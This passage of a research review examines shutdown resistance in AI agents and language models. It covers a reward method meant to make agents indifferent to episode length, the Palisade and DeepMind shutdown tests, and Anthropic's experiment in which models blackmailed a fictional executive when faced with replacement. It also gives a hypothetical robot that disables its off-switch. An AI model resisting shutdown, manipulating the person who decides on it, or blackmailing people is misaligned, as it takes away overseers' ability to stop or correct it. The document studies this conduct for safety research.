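|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. The grid agents' higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who think that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. On the training grids, PPO with the ordinary reward did better, at 0.95 compared with 0.89.

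An agent that presses a delay button half the time could still be safe, the argument goes, because an agent with no preference between two episode lengths will not give anything up to make one more likely. Pressing the button in these grids need not lower the agent's score for the length it ends up with, but real resistance to shutdown would usually take effort away from the task.

Cullen and colleagues tested this with 100 further prompts, in which the language model could influence the person who decides when to shut it down. In their example, leaving the person alone gives a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the person makes a late shutdown much more likely but reduces the coins in both cases, to 8 for an early shutdown and 30 for a late one. The average still rises from 23.5 to 24.5 coins.

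The model with the ordinary reward chose to influence the person 91 per cent of the time, and the model with the new reward did so 47 per cent of the time. This is a large reduction, but a model that fully met the theory's conditions would never have done it. The prompts also do not rule out the possibility that training only taught the model to pick at random between two options, which would give a rate of about 50 per cent.

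The method does not cover an agent that resumes. Shutdown ends every trajectory, and Cullen and colleagues do not discuss pauses or restarts. Their definition also gives little reason to expect the method to help such an agent, because an interruption need not change a trajectory's length.

Suppose the work-cell robot runs for exactly 100 steps and people interrupt it once, releasing it three moves from its work. It loses 33 points. If it had disabled the switch at the start, it would have lost 22. Both trajectories last 100 steps, and the method trains the agent to prefer the better of two trajectories with the same length. The robot would therefore still have a reason to disable the switch. (This example is not from the paper.)

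### Shutdown tests on language models

The most widely discussed tests of resistance to shutdown use existing language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

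According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad does not find the resistance without these instructions surprising, since the models had a task to complete and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

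Palisade varied what the models read about what would happen after the shutdown. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the phrase "You will never run again" seemed to trigger resistance. The researchers speculated that the dramatic wording made the models treat the situation as fiction. But models also resisted when the text made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. This is the closest of these conditions to a pause, although it is not a promise that the model will resume its task. The researchers suspected that training had taught the models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions exactly.

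Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test, described in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team counted a model as complying only if its very next action led to shutdown, so saving its answers first counted as a failure. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, so the percentages are not comparable. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts in each condition.

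| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message during the task, without advance instructions | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 attempts in each. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. When Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

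The threat of replacement made no measurable difference, but the team added it only to instructions that already produced full compliance. The threat might still matter when the instructions are unclear. The result also can't exclude rare resistance, since a model that resists once in 1,000 attempts has more than a one in three chance of never resisting in a test of this size.

What the model stood to lose from its task affected whether it complied. In the failures that remained after the advance instruction, Gemini's reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. Once it had submitted its answers, it had no progress left to lose and always complied. For a program working with files, losing unsaved work is similar to a robot losing its position, because the program has to redo the work after a restart. The team did not test whether a model would comply more readily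 if it knew that it could continue from the same problem.

Readers disagreed about what the results with clear instructions showed. One objected that a model may still recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with its task, and merely give more weight to explicit instructions. In that case, each new kind of unwanted behaviour might need its own instruction. Another participant accepted that a model may protect the particular task a user has given it, but saw no evidence here that it had a lasting goal of its own. This participant thought task protection would be much easier to manage than a lasting goal, because users could tell the model which instructions take priority.

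In an experiment by Anthropic, a company planned to replace the model being tested with a new one. Most models still tried to blackmail a fictional executive when they had no explicit goal and the new model would share their priorities, which meant their work would continue after the shutdown. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

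Some tests group outcomes together even though they differ in whether the agent can later resume. The grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) use one category for a model's response to being paused, replaced or deleted, and they count a request for a backup as resistance. A model that accepts a pause but asks someone to save its work so that it can keep running later could therefore receive the same label as one that tries to prevent its deletion.

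### Testing whether agents learn from resumption

None of these language-model tests measures a learned restart value. The models' weights do not change during the test, and each attempt begins without memory of the others. A model can resist because it expects to lose its task, but it cannot have learned that expectation from earlier attempts. Its training may have included interrupted tasks, but the shutdown tests provide no evidence that those interruptions caused the resistance.

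To find out whether agents learn to resist interruption from how they resume, researchers would have to interrupt them repeatedly during training and vary only the restart state. With a language model, one group could resume with all of its files and notes, while another had to repeat part of its work. Both groups would need the same instructions and number of interruptions. If the second group later resisted more often, that would be evidence that it had learned to do so from how it resumed.

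Riedl and Harrison's five cases come closest to this for a robot, because their agent resumed away from its work while it was still learning. However, they compared methods of returning the robot, not restart states. A small experiment could use one return method, vary the restart state and check the thresholds calculated for the work cell.
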